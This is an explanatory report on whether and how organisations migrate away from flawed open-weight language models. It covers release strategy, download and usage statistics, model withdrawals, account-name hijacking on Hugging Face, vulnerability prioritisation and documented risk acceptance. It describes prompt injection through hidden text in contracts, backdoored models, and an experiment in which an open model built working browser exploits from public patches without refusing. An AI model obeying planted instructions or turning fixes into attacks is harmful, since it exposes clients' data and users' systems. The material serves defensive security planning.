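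A short parallel run can't rule out rare errors. The firm reviews about 2,000 contracts a year, so five weeks would cover roughly 200. If the new model made no serious mistakes in any of them, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, or 30 contracts a year. The flawed model also remains in service during the run, so the firm may need a temporary filter or extra human checks.

The next step is a limited release, in which a few lawyers use the new model for actual work, starting with simple documents such as confidentiality agreements, and report anything odd. Unlike parallel running, this shows how people respond to the new answers. The lawyers may find the answers too long to read, or trust them too readily because they are better written. If a few weeks go well, the firm extends the new model to more staff and harder contracts.

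Throughout, the firm needs to be able to roll back, meaning quickly return to the previous set-up. It should keep all the old parts together and practise restoring them, because the old model may not work with the new instructions or a newer version of the serving software. If the firm is leaving the old model because of a backdoor, though, rolling back would restore the backdoor, so it needs a different fallback, such as a clean copy of the same model or, for a few days, lawyers who read the contracts themselves.

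## How fast do replacements spread, and what happens when a model is withdrawn?

The law firm can put off its migration indefinitely, because its copy of gpt-oss-20b won't stop working when a better model comes out. Popular new models spread within weeks, but much of their growth seems to come from new projects and from users who can switch easily. People often keep using the older models they have already installed, and copies tend to remain in use even after the publisher withdraws a model.

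### Downloads of old and new versions

For *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) collected Hugging Face's published download counts for about 1,500 open-weight language models. Their totals up to May 23, 2026 cover three of the updates in which Sheng and Lu counted negative flips. Older models have had more time to collect downloads, so the last column shows each total divided by the months since release.

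| Model | Released | Total downloads | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct 0.2 | December 2023 | 58.7 million | 2.0 million |
| Mistral 7B Instruct 0.3 | May 2024 | 31.3 million | 1.3 million |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | April 2024 | 42.0 million | 1.7 million |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | July 2024 | 152.4 million | 6.9 million |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | September 2024 | 133.8 million | 6.7 million |
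| Qwen3 8B | April 2025 | 63.0 million | 4.9 million |

Llama 3.1 overtook Llama 3 by a wide margin, but the older Mistral and Qwen models averaged more downloads per month than their successors. These averages don't show which version is ahead now, because Qwen2.5 could have collected many of its downloads before Qwen3 existed.

Download totals are also a rough guide to deployment, since automatic processes distort them and a copy that runs for years may count as one download. A cloud company may serve thousands of customers from a single copy.

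Automatic downloads inflate the counts especially for models from before 2023, so Longpre and colleagues count a download only if the model is less than a year old when downloaded. This is reasonable for measuring popularity, but it leaves out everyone who still uses a two-year-old model for real work.

New fine-tuned models and adapters are a better guide to which models people choose for new projects. According to Lambert and Brand, the share of these on Hugging Face that were built on Meta's models fell from 44% in August 2024 to 11% in February 2026, while Qwen's share rose to 69%. But the 2026 figures don't include a company that fine-tuned Llama in 2024 and still runs the result.

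Some new models are downloaded heavily from the start. A week after its release, gpt-oss-120b had 19 times as many downloads as the tenth-ranked model of similar size had at the same age, and the ratio was still about 20 after six months. Others can lose an early lead. MiniMax M2.1 had four times as many downloads as the tenth-ranked model after a week, but fewer after three months.

### Shares on a routing service

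OpenRouter passes customers' requests to hundreds of models run by different hosts. It counts the tokens each model processes, which measures use more directly than download counts do. The leading models on OpenRouter change quickly. DeepSeek's share of open-model tokens reached 75.6% in June 2025 and fell to 31.1% by January 2026. Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025, and the model had a 27.2% share a month later. The leader kept changing during 2026, according to the investor Tunguz.

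Meta had 37.4% of these tokens in January 2025 and zero by August. The zero is misleading because OpenRouter gave Lambert and Brand figures for only the ten most used open models each month, so any model outside the top ten was counted as unused. Between September 2025 and March 2026, while Meta's recorded share was zero, Llama models were downloaded another 152 million times from Hugging Face. Automated tests account for some of those downloads, but it seems very unlikely that everyone had stopped using Llama.

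OpenRouter's records also show how long people keep using a model. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) grouped users by the month they started using a model and tracked how many stayed. Most groups shrank quickly, but a few early ones lasted. About 40% of the people who started using Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 were still using it in the fifth month, a far higher share than in later groups. No group of users of Meta's open-weight Llama 4 Maverick lasted well. Some users of DeepSeek's models left and later came back.

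Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that people stay with the first model that solves their problem because they build their systems around it. That is plausible and fits the law firm quite well, but the records don't show why anyone stayed.

In-house deployers probably change models less often than these figures suggest. An OpenRouter customer can try another model by changing a name in its requests, without buying hardware or converting files. Over half of the open-model tokens went to role play and storytelling, where changing models does little harm. Aubakirova and colleagues note that people most often run small models themselves, so much of the use of those models doesn't go through OpenRouter. Longpre and colleagues chose not to use OpenRouter's data, partly because it is skewed towards models that customers can't easily get elsewhere.

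### How often projects and organisations change models

Public code gives a more direct view of replacement. Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Models Become Dependencies*, compared successive releases of software from 323 GitHub projects that load open models. They found 1,426 changes to the models in use:

| Change | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Added a model | 1,263 | 88.6% |
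| Removed a model | 119 | 8.3% |
| Replaced one model with another | 44 | 3.1% |

Where the number of models grew, it typically doubled. Changes to ordinary software libraries were very different, and nearly 39% of them were updates to another version of the same library. The study has no such category for models, but a move from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 would presumably count as a replacement, so replacements were rare even with version updates included.

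Developers gave reasons for 328 of the changes. Banyongrakkul and colleagues sorted these reasons into 20 categories, none of which is a security flaw in the old model. The most common reasons were new features and the need for better tests, and only 12 changes happened because someone had retired a model or a feature. There is no sign in these reasons that security notices cause many replacements, but developers explained fewer than a quarter of all changes and might not mention security. Many of the added models also serve only to test the software.

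Surveys of companies suggest more switching. Dataiku reports that 55% of chief information officers had changed language models at least once, mainly to save money, but that figure doesn't show how often they switched. In a 2024 survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, quoted by Willison (2024), security and safety was the most common reason for moving to a new model, at 46%, just ahead of price at 44%. That answer could include worries about where a vendor stores customers' data, so it doesn't show that 46% left a model because of a flaw.

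Companies also seem to underestimate the work. In a survey by the software company Zapier, reported by Pipeline, 89% of executives believed they could switch AI vendors within four weeks. Two-thirds had tried a migration, and 58% of those said it had failed or taken significantly more effort than they expected. The survey covered AI vendors in general, not open-weight models specifically. Zapier and Dataiku both sell software that works with several vendors' models, so they benefit when customers worry about depending on a single vendor.

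### Three withdrawals

Publishers sometimes withdraw a model or dataset instead of just releasing a better one. What users learn from this varies a good deal.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 is an image generator that the company Runway put on Hugging Face in 2022. Its training images came from LAION-5B, a list of links to more than five billion captioned images. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the list included links to suspected child sexual abuse material. LAION, the non-profit behind the dataset, took it offline and in August 2024 published a cleaned replacement, Re-LAION-5B, with 2,236 links removed. People who already had the old list could compare the two and delete the same entries.

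Cleaning the dataset did not change the models already trained on it. Stanford's report had recommended retiring versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safety measures. Runway removed the model from Hugging Face at about the time Re-LAION-5B came out, but described this as a planned retirement of research models it no longer maintained. A deployer that read only Runway's explanation would have had no particular reason to stop using its copy, although the model's licence called for reasonable efforts to use the latest version.

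Copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 soon appeared on the hub. Longpre and colleagues ranked the most downloaded models among those created between August 2024 and August 2025. Two repositories named `stable-diffusion-v1-5` and `stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive` are in the top ten, with 2.4% and 1.1% of the downloads. The model was about two years old by then and was eligible only because the repositories were new. Together, the two copies had more downloads than DeepSeek-R1, which came first with 2.8%.

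Microsoft withdrew its language model WizardLM-2 much more quickly, in April 2024. The team that made it took it down within about a day of releasing it, explaining that it had forgotten a required test for toxic output. The team promised to put the model back after testing it, but doesn't appear to have done so. People who had downloaded the weights uploaded them again, which the licence allowed. The reason for the withdrawal was clear, but users didn't know whether the model would have failed the test, so anyone who kept a copy had to test it themselves.

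Google's withdrawal of Gemma in November 2025 affected only one way of using the model. US Senator Marsha Blackburn had complained that Gemma invented an accusation of sexual misconduct against her. Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, and said that people other than developers had been using it there to ask factual questions. Developers could still use the model through Google's API, and anyone could still download the weights. A company running Gemma in-house could take the episode as a warning not to rely on the model for facts, but it had no update to install, and its copy was as likely to make things up as before.

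### What removal from a hub achieves

Removing a model makes it harder to find, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier for many casual users with bad intentions. More determined users can look for a copy on another site or ask someone who saved one.

Civitai, a site for sharing image-generation models, changed its rules in May 2025 and deleted at least 50,000 models designed to imitate real people. Users then uploaded some of them to Hugging Face under uninformative names such as "Test model", according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Two researchers at the University of Zurich had a list of the deleted models with the SHA-256 hash of each file. A hub could use such a list to find exact copies, whatever their names.

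Removing a model doesn't affect files on a deployer's own disk, but a system that downloads the model at every start will fail the next time it restarts, and that error may be the deployer's first sign of the removal. Whoever is on duty will probably try to restore the service by searching for another copy under a similar name. Some of those copies will be genuine, but a backdoored one would look the same. The safe course is to compare the new file's digest with one recorded before the removal, if the organisation kept one.

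A publisher that wants to warn existing users could take down the weights but leave the page up. The page could explain the flaw, list the digests of the affected files and name a replacement.

### Reuse of a deleted account's name

Deleting a publisher's whole account can do more harm than removing a single model. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, an investigation of Hugging Face for Palo Alto Networks, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) found that anyone could register the name of a deleted account. The new owner could then create a model at the old model's address, and programs that fetched the model by name would download the new owner's files.

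If the publisher deleted its account, programs that need the model fail until someone else takes the name, so their operators have a chance to notice. A takeover of the name is harder to notice if the publisher first transferred the model to another account, as might happen when one company buys another. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one, so the programs keep working. If the publisher then deletes the old account and a stranger registers its name, the redirect stops and the programs receive the stranger's files without any interruption that would alert the operator.

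Saraf and Balassiano tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services that offer models from Hugging Face. On each, they found models whose original accounts no longer existed. They registered one of those account names, uploaded a model containing code that connected back to their own machine, and deployed it. On both services, this gave them access to the environment running the model. They also found thousands of public code repositories that referred to models whose account names were available to register.

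They reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for models whose publisher has disappeared and blocks their deployment. This protects Vertex AI's customers, but not companies that download models directly from Hugging Face.

Pinning a full commit hash prevents the switch. If the stranger's repository doesn't contain that commit, the download fails. It can contain the commit only if the stranger uploads the original files and history, in which case the deployer gets the original model. Saraf and Balassiano also recommend keeping a checked copy in the organisation's own storage, which protects against ordinary removals as well.

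### When a cloud host retires a model

Customers who use an open-weight model through a cloud service lose access when the provider retires it. Amazon and Microsoft publish retirement dates for the models in their clouds, including open-weight ones. Amazon's Bedrock service stopped offering Meta's Llama 2 chat models in 2024. Anyone with a copy of the weights can still run Llama 2, but Bedrock customers had to switch models or run Llama 2 somewhere else by the deadline.

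The best evidence on how people handle such deadlines comes from closed models. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched GitHub for code changes that moved applications off models or services that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google retired. After correcting for false matches, Kim estimates that 82% of these migrations came after the shutdown date. In the uncorrected data, the median migration came 39 days late.

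Kim says the late changes came after the applications had started to fail, which goes further than the evidence. Two people read a sample of these changes and classed 40% as repairs to a working service, 45% as apparently planned changes that didn't mention a failure, and 14% as only tidying up lists of models. Some of the applications may not have been in use, but the search can't find applications that broke and that nobody fixed.

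More notice seems to help, though the pattern is uneven. These are some of the uncorrected figures:

| Retired model or service | Days of notice | Migrations after shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 | 79% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 114 | 98% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | 181 | 59% |
| GPT-4 vision preview | 183 | 97% |
| GPT-4o realtime preview | 234 | 71% |
| OpenAI Assistants API | 365 | 14% |

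Kim calculates that multiplying the notice period by about 2.7 cuts the odds of a late migration by roughly three-quarters. However, Kim counts thousands of code changes as evidence about notice periods while comparing only 13 retirements, and much of the link between longer notice and fewer late migrations comes from the Assistants API. Developers may have planned ahead in that case because leaving the service meant rewriting code instead of changing a model name. A firm date may matter too. Google postponed the shutdown of Gemini 2.0 Flash by two months, and developers moved away from it steadily, with no rush around either date.

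Unlike these developers, customers of an open-weight model can download the same weights and run them with another host or on their own machines, so they have to move by the deadline but can keep the same model. They still need to do some testing, because the new host's serving software and template may differ. A customer that fine-tuned the model on the old host's platform also has to download its fine-tuned weights before the shutdown, if the host allows it.

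Those who do change models often seem to do it without much testing. Only 4.5% of the matching changes in Kim's data mention a set of tests for the model's answers. About 8% of the genuine migrations involved a failure that the application had hidden from its users. For example, one dog-breed app had answered "Golden Retriever" to every photo. A shutdown date eventually gets people off an old model, which no notice can do for a copy on a law firm's own server. But a shutdown date doesn't ensure that anyone checks the replacement.

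## When is it reasonable not to migrate, and who decides?

The law firm may be right to keep its model even after learning of a flaw. The replacement may be easier to manipulate, as Gemma 3 was, or the firm may not use the part of the software that has the bug. But firms also keep flawed models because nobody got round to deciding, and outsiders can't tell whether a firm chose to keep its model or never made a decision.

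### Four possible responses

NIST's *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022) lists four ways to respond to a known flaw. It is meant for ordinary software, but the responses also apply to AI models.

| Response | What it means | What the law firm could do about hidden instructions in contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Live with the risk, because existing safeguards are enough or the harm would be small | Keep the chatbot as it is, since a lawyer reads every contract anyway |
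| Mitigate | Remove the flaw, or add safeguards that make it harder to exploit | Switch to a model that resists such instructions better, or add a filter |
| Transfer | Share the consequences with someone else | Buy insurance, or rent a model from a host that looks after it |
| Avoid | Get rid of whatever attackers could use | Stop giving the chatbot contracts from outside |

A firm that decides against migration still has many other ways to mitigate the risk. Souppaya and Scarfone write that, with ordinary software, only installing a patch or a newer version completely removes a flaw without also removing functions. Replacing a model rarely removes its vulnerability to manipulation completely, because the new model will usually be vulnerable to some attacks too. Even a firm that migrates therefore accepts part of the risk.

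Transferring the risk is probably the least useful response for a law firm. Insurance may pay for a leak, but it can't make a client's documents secret again. Renting a model from a host means sending those documents to another company, which may be what the firm wanted to avoid by running the model itself.

### Putting a flaw through SSVC

The four responses don't tell the firm how soon to act. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a method for deciding that. The version for deployers, set out in CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Patch Deployment*, has four inputs:

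| Input | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Exploitation | None known; a method is public; attacks are happening |
| Exposure of the system | Small (local or tightly controlled); controlled (networked, with some restrictions); open (such as a public website) |
| Can attackers automate the attack? | No; yes |
| Harm to people and to the organisation's work | Low; medium; high; very high |

These answers combine in 72 ways, and a table assigns one of four outcomes to each. "Defer" means doing nothing for now, and "scheduled" means acting during regular maintenance. "Out-of-cycle" means acting at the next opportunity, with overtime if necessary. "Immediate" means having everyone work on the problem, even if normal work has to stop.

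The hidden text that makes the law firm's model report no unusual terms counts as a public method, because hiding instructions in documents is a well-known trick, even if nobody has published an attack on this particular model. Exposure is controlled, because only staff can use the chatbot. Attackers can't easily automate the attack, since they have to be negotiating with the firm before anyone there will open their contract. If a missed clause would only slow the firm's work, the harm is low and the outcome is "defer".

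The same flaw gets other outcomes elsewhere:

| System | Exploitation | Exposure | Automatable | Harm | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The law firm's staff chatbot | Public method | Controlled | No | Low | Defer |
| The same chatbot, counting clients' losses | Public method | Controlled | No | Medium | Scheduled |
| A public website that reviews uploaded contracts | Public method | Open | Yes | Low | Scheduled |
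| A hospital website that answers questions about medicines | Public method | Open | Yes | High | Out-of-cycle |
| The hospital website once attacks begin | Attacks happening | Open | Yes | High | Immediate |

The second row matters most to the law firm. SSVC treats financial harm to people as a safety issue, so if a client could lose a lot of money over a missed clause, the harm is arguably medium and the firm should schedule a response. If the firm considers only its own work, it will get "defer" and mistakenly think it has applied SSVC correctly.

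A safeguard can change the answers. If the public contract website required a client account, exposure would fall to "controlled" and the attack would be harder to automate, which could lower the outcome to "defer". CERT/CC accepts that a deployer in that position may never need the fix, even if one comes out later. But such a safeguard works only until someone changes the setting. A filter for hidden instructions is also less convincing than a login, because under SSVC a safeguard should interrupt the attack reliably, and filters miss some attempts.

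CERT/CC designed the method around patches, which a deployer can often install in an afternoon. Migrating to a new model takes longer, so for the hospital, "immediate" would have to mean switching the chatbot off and working on a replacement afterwards.

Organisations can adjust the table to suit the risk they are willing to take. CERT/CC accepts that two teams may give the same combination different priorities, provided each team documents its choice and applies it consistently. These conditions rule out choosing the priority after seeing what the migration would cost.

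The US government uses a simpler table for its own agencies. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) requires them to fix high-risk flaws quickly and lets them put off low-risk ones. The table has four inputs with two possible values each: whether the flaw is on the government's list of exploited vulnerabilities, whether the machine is open to the public, whether attackers can automate the attack, and whether they gain partial or total control. Suppose the llama.cpp flaw of November 2026 allows total control through an automated attack and isn't on the list. Under the deadlines in CERT/CC's *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE*, an agency would have three days to fix a public server and 60 days to fix an internal one. If attackers couldn't automate the attack, the fix for the internal server could wait until its next major upgrade.

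Like other tools built on CVE numbers, this table doesn't work well for behavioural flaws. CISA publishes the answers to three of the four questions for every flaw with a CVE number. For a jailbreak, an agency would have to work out those answers itself, and even a jailbreak that criminals use every day would count as unlisted.

### Testing the reasons for staying

The most convincing reason not to migrate is that attackers can't reach the flaw, provided someone can check this. A firm that runs llama.cpp on one machine can confirm in a few minutes that it doesn't use the RPC server, in which case the November flaw gives it no reason to hurry. Behavioural flaws are much harder to rule out this way, because text gets into a model by many routes. Even a chatbot that reads only a firm's internal folders will read contracts and emails that outsiders wrote.

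Disconnecting the machine also isn't enough to justify keeping an old model. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) gives the example of a defence analyst who uses a model on a network with no outside connection and asks it how to cause a chemical plant accident, supposedly for a training exercise. Weak safeguards matter in that case even if no outsider can reach the model. "Attackers can't reach it" is a poor reason not to migrate if nobody has traced where the model's input comes from and who can ask it for what.

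Another common reason not to migrate is that the replacement is worse at the job. This is a good reason if the firm has run both models on its own work and the new one fails on cases that matter, such as liability clauses the old one always caught. It isn't a good reason if the firm tried only one replacement, or tried the new model with instructions written to correct the old one's habits. Poor results rule out only the replacement tested, so the firm can still test another or add safeguards to the model it has.

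An organization may also have reason not to migrate because it would have to test everything again. Souppaya and Scarfone count testing and certification among the valid reasons to delay a patch. In heavily regulated fields, for instance, a manufacturer may require customers to wait for an update because people's safety depends on the equipment, and a customer that installs it early may void its warranty. A hospital could reasonably wait in the same way to replace a model in its approved diagnostic software.

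This reason is weaker for the law firm. A lawyer could read the 120 changed answers in the earlier example in about 20 hours, though retraining the adapter and running both models would add to the cost. Testing costs also justify a delay better than a refusal, because they tend to grow. Souppaya and Scarfone warn that putting off routine patches makes an emergency harder to handle, since the new patch may depend on all the ones the organisation skipped. Similarly, a firm that skips three generations of models may have to change its hardware, serving software and instructions all at once, in a hurry. If the law firm has no test set, it can't really argue that testing the new model is too expensive, because it never properly tested the old one.

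If the firm is about to retire the chatbot, migrating first may waste money. This is a good reason not to migrate when the retirement has a date, a budget and someone in charge of it. The US government's rules for network equipment that its makers no longer update work roughly this way. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, agencies must move to a supported version immediately if one exists, unless that would disrupt critical work, and must list all such equipment within three months. A plan to replace the chatbot soon is not a good reason to wait if it has no date or if the date has already slipped twice.

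The last reason is that results have to be reproducible. A bank may need to show an auditor how its model reached a decision last year, or a researcher may need to rerun a published analysis. But this mostly justifies storing the old model with its template, settings and serving software, and running it on an isolated machine when someone asks, which the bank can do without using the flawed model for current customers.

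The need for consistent results is a stronger reason not to migrate in the middle of a study. If a hospital has used one model to classify 60,000 of 100,000 patient records, switching now could make differences between the models look like differences between the patients. The hospital could reasonably finish with the old model, ideally on a machine that handles only those records. Anyone relying on this argument should first check that the old set-up gives the same answer when it processes the same record twice. If it adds randomness to its answers, or updates its serving software whenever it restarts, the results may never have been reproducible.

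### What staying costs

Suppose the law firm's chatbot can search other clients' files, and the firm estimates a 2% chance each month that a hidden instruction will cause a leak. A leak would cost the firm $500,000 in damages and lost business, so the expected loss is $10,000 a month. A filter that stops 60% of attacks for $1,000 a month would cut the expected loss to $4,000, so keeping the current model would cost $5,000 a month in total.

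Migrating would cost $40,000 once. The new model would still leave a 0.2% monthly chance of the same leak, or $1,000 a month. Migrating therefore saves $4,000 a month and pays for itself in 10 months. If someone then publishes a working attack on the old model and the chance of a leak rises to 10%, the sum changes a great deal:

| | No public attack | Public attack |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly chance of a leak without the filter | 2% | 10% |
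| Expected monthly loss without the filter | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| Expected monthly loss with the filter | $4,000 | $20,000 |
| Monthly cost of staying, filter included | $5,000 | $21,000 |
| Monthly cost after migrating | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Monthly saving from migrating | $4,000 | $20,000 |
| Time for the $40,000 to pay back | 10 months | 2 months |

Planned retirement can be a good reason not to migrate. On the same figures, if the firm will definitely shut the chatbot down in eight months, staying costs $40,000 over that time and migrating costs $48,000, so staying is slightly cheaper. If there is a public attack, staying would cost $168,000, and the firm should migrate or shut the chatbot down early.

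The weak point in this calculation is the 2% monthly chance of a leak. If the true figure is 1%, the migration takes 20 months to pay back instead of 10, and the firm has no good way to tell which figure is right. Without the filter, it would have an 89% chance of going a year without a leak if the monthly chance were 1%, and a 78% chance if it were 2%, so a year without a leak is very weak evidence for the lower figure. A firm can more easily find out whether an attack is public, and in this example that matters more than getting the 2% exactly right.

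The $4,000 monthly loss is also only an average. Over ten months with the filter, the firm will probably lose nothing, but it has about an 8% chance of losing $500,000. If a loss of that size would close the firm, it should migrate sooner than the payback time suggests, or buy insurance.

The sum counts only the firm's own loss of $500,000, but a client whose negotiating position leaks to a competitor may lose much more. Suppose a leak costs clients a further $1.5 million that they never recover, so the loss never appears in the firm's accounts. If the firm includes it anyway, staying on the old model costs $17,000 a month, the new model's remaining risk costs $4,000 a month, and the migration pays for itself in about three months.

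Some harms should not be weighed against the money saved by delaying migration. If a hospital's chatbot gives a patient the wrong dose, the hospital's savings don't make up for it, because the patient didn't agree to the risk and gains nothing from the delay. A firm might ask itself whether it would be comfortable telling its clients about the flaw and why it is keeping the model. If it wouldn't be, it has probably left their interests out of its calculation.

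### How quickly a fix becomes an attack

The jump from 2% to 10% may now come with very little warning, because AI models can work out an attack by studying the fix. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports an experiment by the research organisation Epoch AI. The experiment tested GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Z.ai released in August 2026, on the web browser Firefox.

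Mozilla publishes fixes in Firefox's source code before the version containing them reaches users. *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Mozilla describes these fixes in the code as ordinary improvements. An open model received a version of Firefox, some simple tools and the information public on the day of that version's release. It had to find the changes that fixed security flaws and build a web page that could steal a file from any visitor.

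GLM 5.3 did this for all six versions released between September 17 and October 26. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. The model never refused, and no provider's safeguards stopped the work, although Ament and colleagues presented the task as a security exercise.

The $1,000 doesn't include preparation. Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including early tests and a realistic offline set-up, and about as much on Google's Chrome browser without producing a working attack. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also relied on a second, previously unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on October 27.

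Ament and colleagues mainly want developers to get fixes to users faster, but the result also affects anyone deciding whether to wait. The lack of a published attack used to be some comfort for weeks after a fix came out, but now it may mean little after two days. CISA (2026) gave a similar reason for its new deadlines, warning that AI may shorten the time between a patch and the first attacks.

llama.cpp, Ollama and vLLM are also open to this kind of attack in principle, because their developers publish the source code. The experiment didn't include them, so the cost of attacking them could be higher or lower. Still, a deployer has good reason to install security updates to its serving software within days, and these updates rarely require the testing that a new model does.

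The experiment is less relevant to replacing the weights. A source code fix shows fairly clearly what was wrong, whereas two sets of weights differ by billions of small numerical changes. An attacker would probably learn more from the advisory, particularly if it includes the wording that manipulates the model or the trigger for a backdoor.

However, deployers may not have time to migrate once an attack appears. If the law firm's migration takes three months, the firm would face $63,000 in expected losses and filter fees during that time, more than the migration itself costs. A firm that decides not to migrate needs a measure it can take the day an attack appears, such as cutting off the chatbot's access to other clients' files.

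Attackers' tools also improve quickly. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two recent open-weight models were about as good at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts the gap at six to seven months for GLM 5.3. A firm that decides in January that an attack would be too difficult for most criminals should probably check again by the summer.

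### When nobody decides

Souppaya and Scarfone write, "By default, an organization accepts the risk posed by using its software." A firm that keeps running a flawed model therefore accepts the flaw, even if nobody signs anything.

This can easily happen with an open-weight model. Suppose an engineer at the law firm downloaded `contracts.gguf` as a side project, the lawyers came to depend on it, and the engineer then left. The IT department maintains the server but thinks of the model as the lawyers' tool, while the lawyers assume that IT keeps it secure. When a notice comes out, nobody reads it, and anyone who did might not feel entitled to switch the chatbot off.

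An organisation that runs open weights on its own systems takes on work that a closed model's provider would partly handle. Cooley lists access controls, monitoring, safeguards against inappropriate content and vulnerability management among these duties. *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) introduced Microsoft and NVIDIA's guidance on this work. The guidance sorts the risks into five categories and 30 more specific types, according to Markovic, and stresses that the risk depends on the use and the surrounding safeguards as well as the model. This is a reason to involve the people who use the model, since the IT department may not know that lawyers have stopped reading certain clauses themselves.

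Nobody seems to have published a survey of who is responsible for open-weight models inside organisations, or how often they decide to keep a flawed one. Some evidence comes from ordinary software. The security company Tenable, citing Verizon's annual report on data breaches, says that organisations fully fixed a smaller share of the vulnerabilities it tracked in 2025 than the 38% fixed the year before. CERT/CC observes that deployers often have too much other work to patch as quickly as they would like. Neither source shows how many flaws organisations chose to leave unfixed.

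Souppaya and Scarfone also describe a long-running disagreement between security staff and the managers who depend on the software. Managers tend to see disruption from patching as self-inflicted and disruption from an attack as somebody else's fault. That makes waiting feel safer than it is, because the organisation can choose when to patch but not when an attack comes.

At the law firm, the decision probably belongs to the partner who runs the contracts practice. That partner can pay for a migration, can tell lawyers to stop using the chatbot, and has to answer to the clients. IT staff should supply the evidence, and they need a way to appeal to the firm's management if they disagree, because every delay saves money in the partner's own budget. It helps to settle these roles before a notice arrives. Souppaya and Scarfone consider it unrealistic to work out the best response to each new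 flaw from scratch, and advise organisations to group their systems and plan the responses in advance.

### A record of the decision

A firm that decides to stay should write down why, in enough detail that someone else could tell when the reasons no longer hold. Plenty of records would say only "Low risk, accepted by IT". The law firm's could look like this:

| Entry | What the firm records |
|---|---|
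| Flaw and copy | Hidden text in a contract can manipulate the model. Affects `contracts.gguf`, with its digest and the version of the serving software |
| Owner | The partner who runs the contracts practice, by name |
| Evidence | On March 3 the model obeyed 20 of 50 hidden instructions without the filter and 8 with it. The best replacement missed six liability clauses that the old model caught |
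| Compensating controls | The filter; no access to other clients' files; a lawyer reads every liability clause |
| Expiry date | September 3. The chatbot goes offline that day unless the partner renews the decision |
| Events that reopen the decision | A public attack on this model, a leak or near miss, new powers for the chatbot, a change to the filter, a better replacement, the owner's departure |

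The decision not to migrate should be owned by a person rather than a department, where it might be forgotten without anyone noticing. If that person leaves, the decision needs a new owner, who may reasonably decide differently.

The evidence should include unfavorable results. The filter in this record still lets eight of the 50 instructions through, so the firm also needs lawyers to read the liability clauses. The record should also note gaps in the evidence, such as the missing signature, which Microsoft and NVIDIA advise recording as an open risk.

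Compensating controls need checking after the firm sets them up. Souppaya and Scarfone advise organisations to confirm that nobody has turned off a safeguard, let the insurance lapse or restarted a machine that was supposed to be retired. The law firm could test the chatbot each month with a few contracts that contain harmless hidden instructions. The firm should also ask whether the lawyers still read the liability clauses.

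With an expiry date, the chatbot goes offline unless somebody agrees to keep it, rather than the firm accepting the risk until somebody objects. Six months seems reasonable for the law firm, given how fast attackers' tools improve, but the hospital website would need a much shorter period. Souppaya and Scarfone suggest something similar for routine patches, where users have some choice about when to install but lose network access if they haven't done so when the grace period ends.

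Some events that reopen the decision are easy to miss. If the firm lets the chatbot send emails, the old decision no longer applies, even though the model and the flaw are the same. Whoever approves changes to the chatbot therefore needs to know the record exists. The firm also needs someone to keep reading notices about a model it has already decided not to replace.

If the partner renews the decision three times for the same reasons, the firm should stop treating it as temporary. Souppaya and Scarfone recommend giving systems with long-term exceptions their own maintenance plan, with lasting safeguards such as isolation from the rest of the network. They also recommend checking periodically whether such a system is still worth what it costs to protect. A two-year-old chatbot may well not be worth it if it needs a filter and a separate machine, and a lawyer still has to read the important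 clauses.

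## What do laws, standards and licences require?

The partner at the law firm can keep the old model without asking a regulator. Most rules on notices and updates apply to companies that sell products, and an organisation that builds a chatbot for its own staff usually isn't selling anything. It has more duties if it uses the model for something sensitive, such as hiring, or works in a regulated field.

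| Instrument | Whom it binds | What it requires about flaws | Open-weight models | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Sellers of connected software and hardware; lightly, organisations that sustain open-source projects | Report exploited flaws, tell users, supply security updates | Bare weights are probably outside it, but products that contain them are covered | Reporting since September 11, 2026; most other duties from December 11, 2027 |
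| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers and a few modifiers | Documentation; incident reports for the most powerful models | Partly exempt | Since August 2, 2025 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers | Correct problems, warn each other, suspend use | Not exempt | From December 2, 2027 for hiring and similar uses |
| UK code and ETSI standard | Nobody, unless a contract requires them | Provide updates, retest after major ones | Included | Published from 2025 |
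| US federal directives | Federal agencies | Fix flaws by a deadline, stop non-compliant uses | Not exempt | In force |
| US medical device law | Device makers | Monitor and patch; seek review of significant changes | Not exempt | In force |
| Some RAIL licences | Whoever accepts the licence | Make reasonable efforts to use the latest version | Written for them | From the download |
| Permissive licences | Whoever accepts the licence | Nothing | Written for software, also used for models | From the download |

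### The Cyber Resilience Act

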